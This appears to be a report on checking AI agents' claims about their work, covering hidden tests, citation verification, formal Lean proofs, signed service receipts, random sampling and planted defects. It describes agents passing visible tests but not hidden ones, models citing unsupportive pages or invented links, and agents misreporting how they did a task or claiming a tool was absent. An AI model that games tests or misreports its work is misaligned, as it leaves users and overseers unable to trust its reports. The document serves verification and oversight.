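The largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the project. The largest was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. But size was only a rough guide, since some small tasks also involve difficult interactions between features.

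Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which seems too strong for some cases. An agent that builds each feature properly but fails to make the features work together may simply have made a mistake, though the remedy for the user is the same either way.

Hidden tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and they lose their value once the agent has seen them. They also take work to write, and the benchmark has an average of 93 per task. A user with less time could hold back a few realistic examples and test the work on them after the agent says it has finished.

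### Opening the cited sources

For a research report, the matching check is to open the sources and see whether they support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) automated this check for 14 models answering research questions. Among the frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link and only glances at the headline can therefore miss that the page doesn't support the claim.

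More searching made the citations less accurate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

These scores may be somewhat harsh because the LLM judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. It also reports that models made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. Even the more favourable figures justify opening the source behind any claim that a decision depends on.

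A program can quickly check whether a cited web address is real by fetching the page again. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) caught 78.4% of invented web addresses this way, which added less than a second. Reading the page to see whether it supports the claim takes a person minutes. Neither step shows whether the source is right, or whether the agent missed a better one that disagrees.

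### Proofs that a computer can check

For mathematics and some software, an agent can write its argument in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows as written, and nobody has to trust the agent or understand its reasoning.

The remaining risk is that the theorem as written isn't the one the user meant. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists simple ways this can happen. An empty file compiles without errors. So does a file that defines a mathematical concept as just "True", or one that states only half of an "if and only if" theorem. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for a missing proof. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites criteria that guard against such cases: the statement should match a trusted version, the files should build cleanly, the proof should be of that exact theorem, and an independent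 kernel should accept it.

Translating a statement into Lean used to be a major source of error. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but two LLM judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Newer models are much better at this. When the judge rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a closer review found only four were wrong.

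People make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated statements from 50 papers by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11. So an expert still has to read the formal statement carefully, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof. The method's main drawback is that most work reports contain nothing that anyone could state as a theorem.

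### Receipts from the service

When an agent acts through an outside service, such as a bank or a booking system, the service has its own record of what happened. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes turning that record into a receipt. The service writes down what it received and returned, encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with a secret key and posts it to a public log. The agent never has the key, so it can't forge a receipt.

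Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing, and verifying one takes 0.28. The main obstacle is that services have to take part, and none did when Figuera wrote the proposal in May 2026. A service could also collude with whoever runs the agent, and the public log might not return every receipt. If the agent never calls the service, there is no receipt, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or did something elsewhere.

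In a small experiment with a simpler check, wshoffner.dev's *How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* asked 78 agents to find and use a formatting tool on a company's website. The tool added a signed timestamp to each response. A success counted only if the signature was valid, the time fell within the right round and no other agent had used the same signature. This verified 53 successes. One of these agents had completed the task but gave a false account of how it did so: it listed a single request, although the task needed at least two.

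The receipts were no help with false claims of absence. In one round, the tool was at an unusual address and none of the eight agents found it. Five of them reported that the site had no such tool.

If a service doesn't issue receipts, the harness can sign its own record of each tool call. In Basu's test on responses with deliberately inserted errors, this method caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls and 87.6% of the wrong counts, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. It guards against invented calls, but the user still has to trust whoever runs the harness. Any receipt, whoever signs it, covers only the request and the reply, so a bank's receipt can confirm that it received a payment order even if the order named the wrong account.

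### What a few checks can show

Few users have time to check every claim, but even a small random sample can be informative. If a fraction q of an agent's claims is false and a user checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20% of the claims are false, which is close to the share in Yang and colleagues' test set, a user who checks ten at random has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of picking at least one false claim. If only 2% are false, the chance is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and the user would need about 114 checks to reach 90%.

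Ten checks will therefore usually expose a very unreliable agent, but they can't show that an agent is reliable. Even if all ten claims hold up, the result is statistically compatible with up to 26% of the agent's claims being false. The formula also only holds if each check detects a false claim every time. If checks detect false claims only half the time, the 89% drops to 65%. The sample has to be random, because the claims that are easiest to check, such as those about file edits, are probably true more often than the rest.

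In a review, the main worry is what the agent skipped, and a planted defect tests for this directly. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed a defect 16.8% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 98.2% of the time when they had not. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't read those lines. After a miss, the probability that it didn't is

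0.982 ÷ (0.982 + 0.168) ≈ 0.85

So one miss raises the probability from 50% to about 85%. If the agent reports the defect instead, the probability falls to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.832), or about 2%.

How much a miss shows depends on the user's initial estimate and on how hard the defect is to spot. A user who thought there was only a 10% chance that the agent hadn't read the lines should raise that estimate to 39% after a miss. If agents missed the defect 60% of the time even after reading the lines, a miss would raise a 50% estimate only to 62%. A reported defect is evidence only about the lines that contain it, so a user with a large folder should plant several in different places. Someone has to make the defects realistic, keep them out of any live system and remove them afterwards.

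### Matching the check to the stakes

The right check depends on whether an error would show up in normal use and whether anyone could still undo the damage.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors show up quickly** | Use the work and see | Try it on a copy or a small part first |
| **Errors stay hidden** | Hidden tests, random samples and planted defects | Independent checks of every important claim before anyone acts |

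A user can test an agent's security review by planting a defect and seeing whether the agent finds it. If the agent misses it, the user can order another review, but that may be too late if the company has already released the software based on the first one.

Advani recommends using lightweight classifiers to pick out suspicious runs and keeping direct checks of the environment for higher-stakes work. This makes sense when there are thousands of runs and most errors are small, but a run that could do serious harm should get a direct check whether or not it looks suspicious. Combining checks with different weaknesses also helps. Running the same tests twice adds little, while a hidden test and a look at the database can each catch errors that the other misses.

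A company that learns of a wrong payment within a minute may still be able to stop it, but making the action reversible is often a better use of effort. An agent can run a database change on a copy, and a person can inspect the result before approving the same command for the live system. The company can also hold emails in an outbox for an hour and back up files before the agent deletes them.
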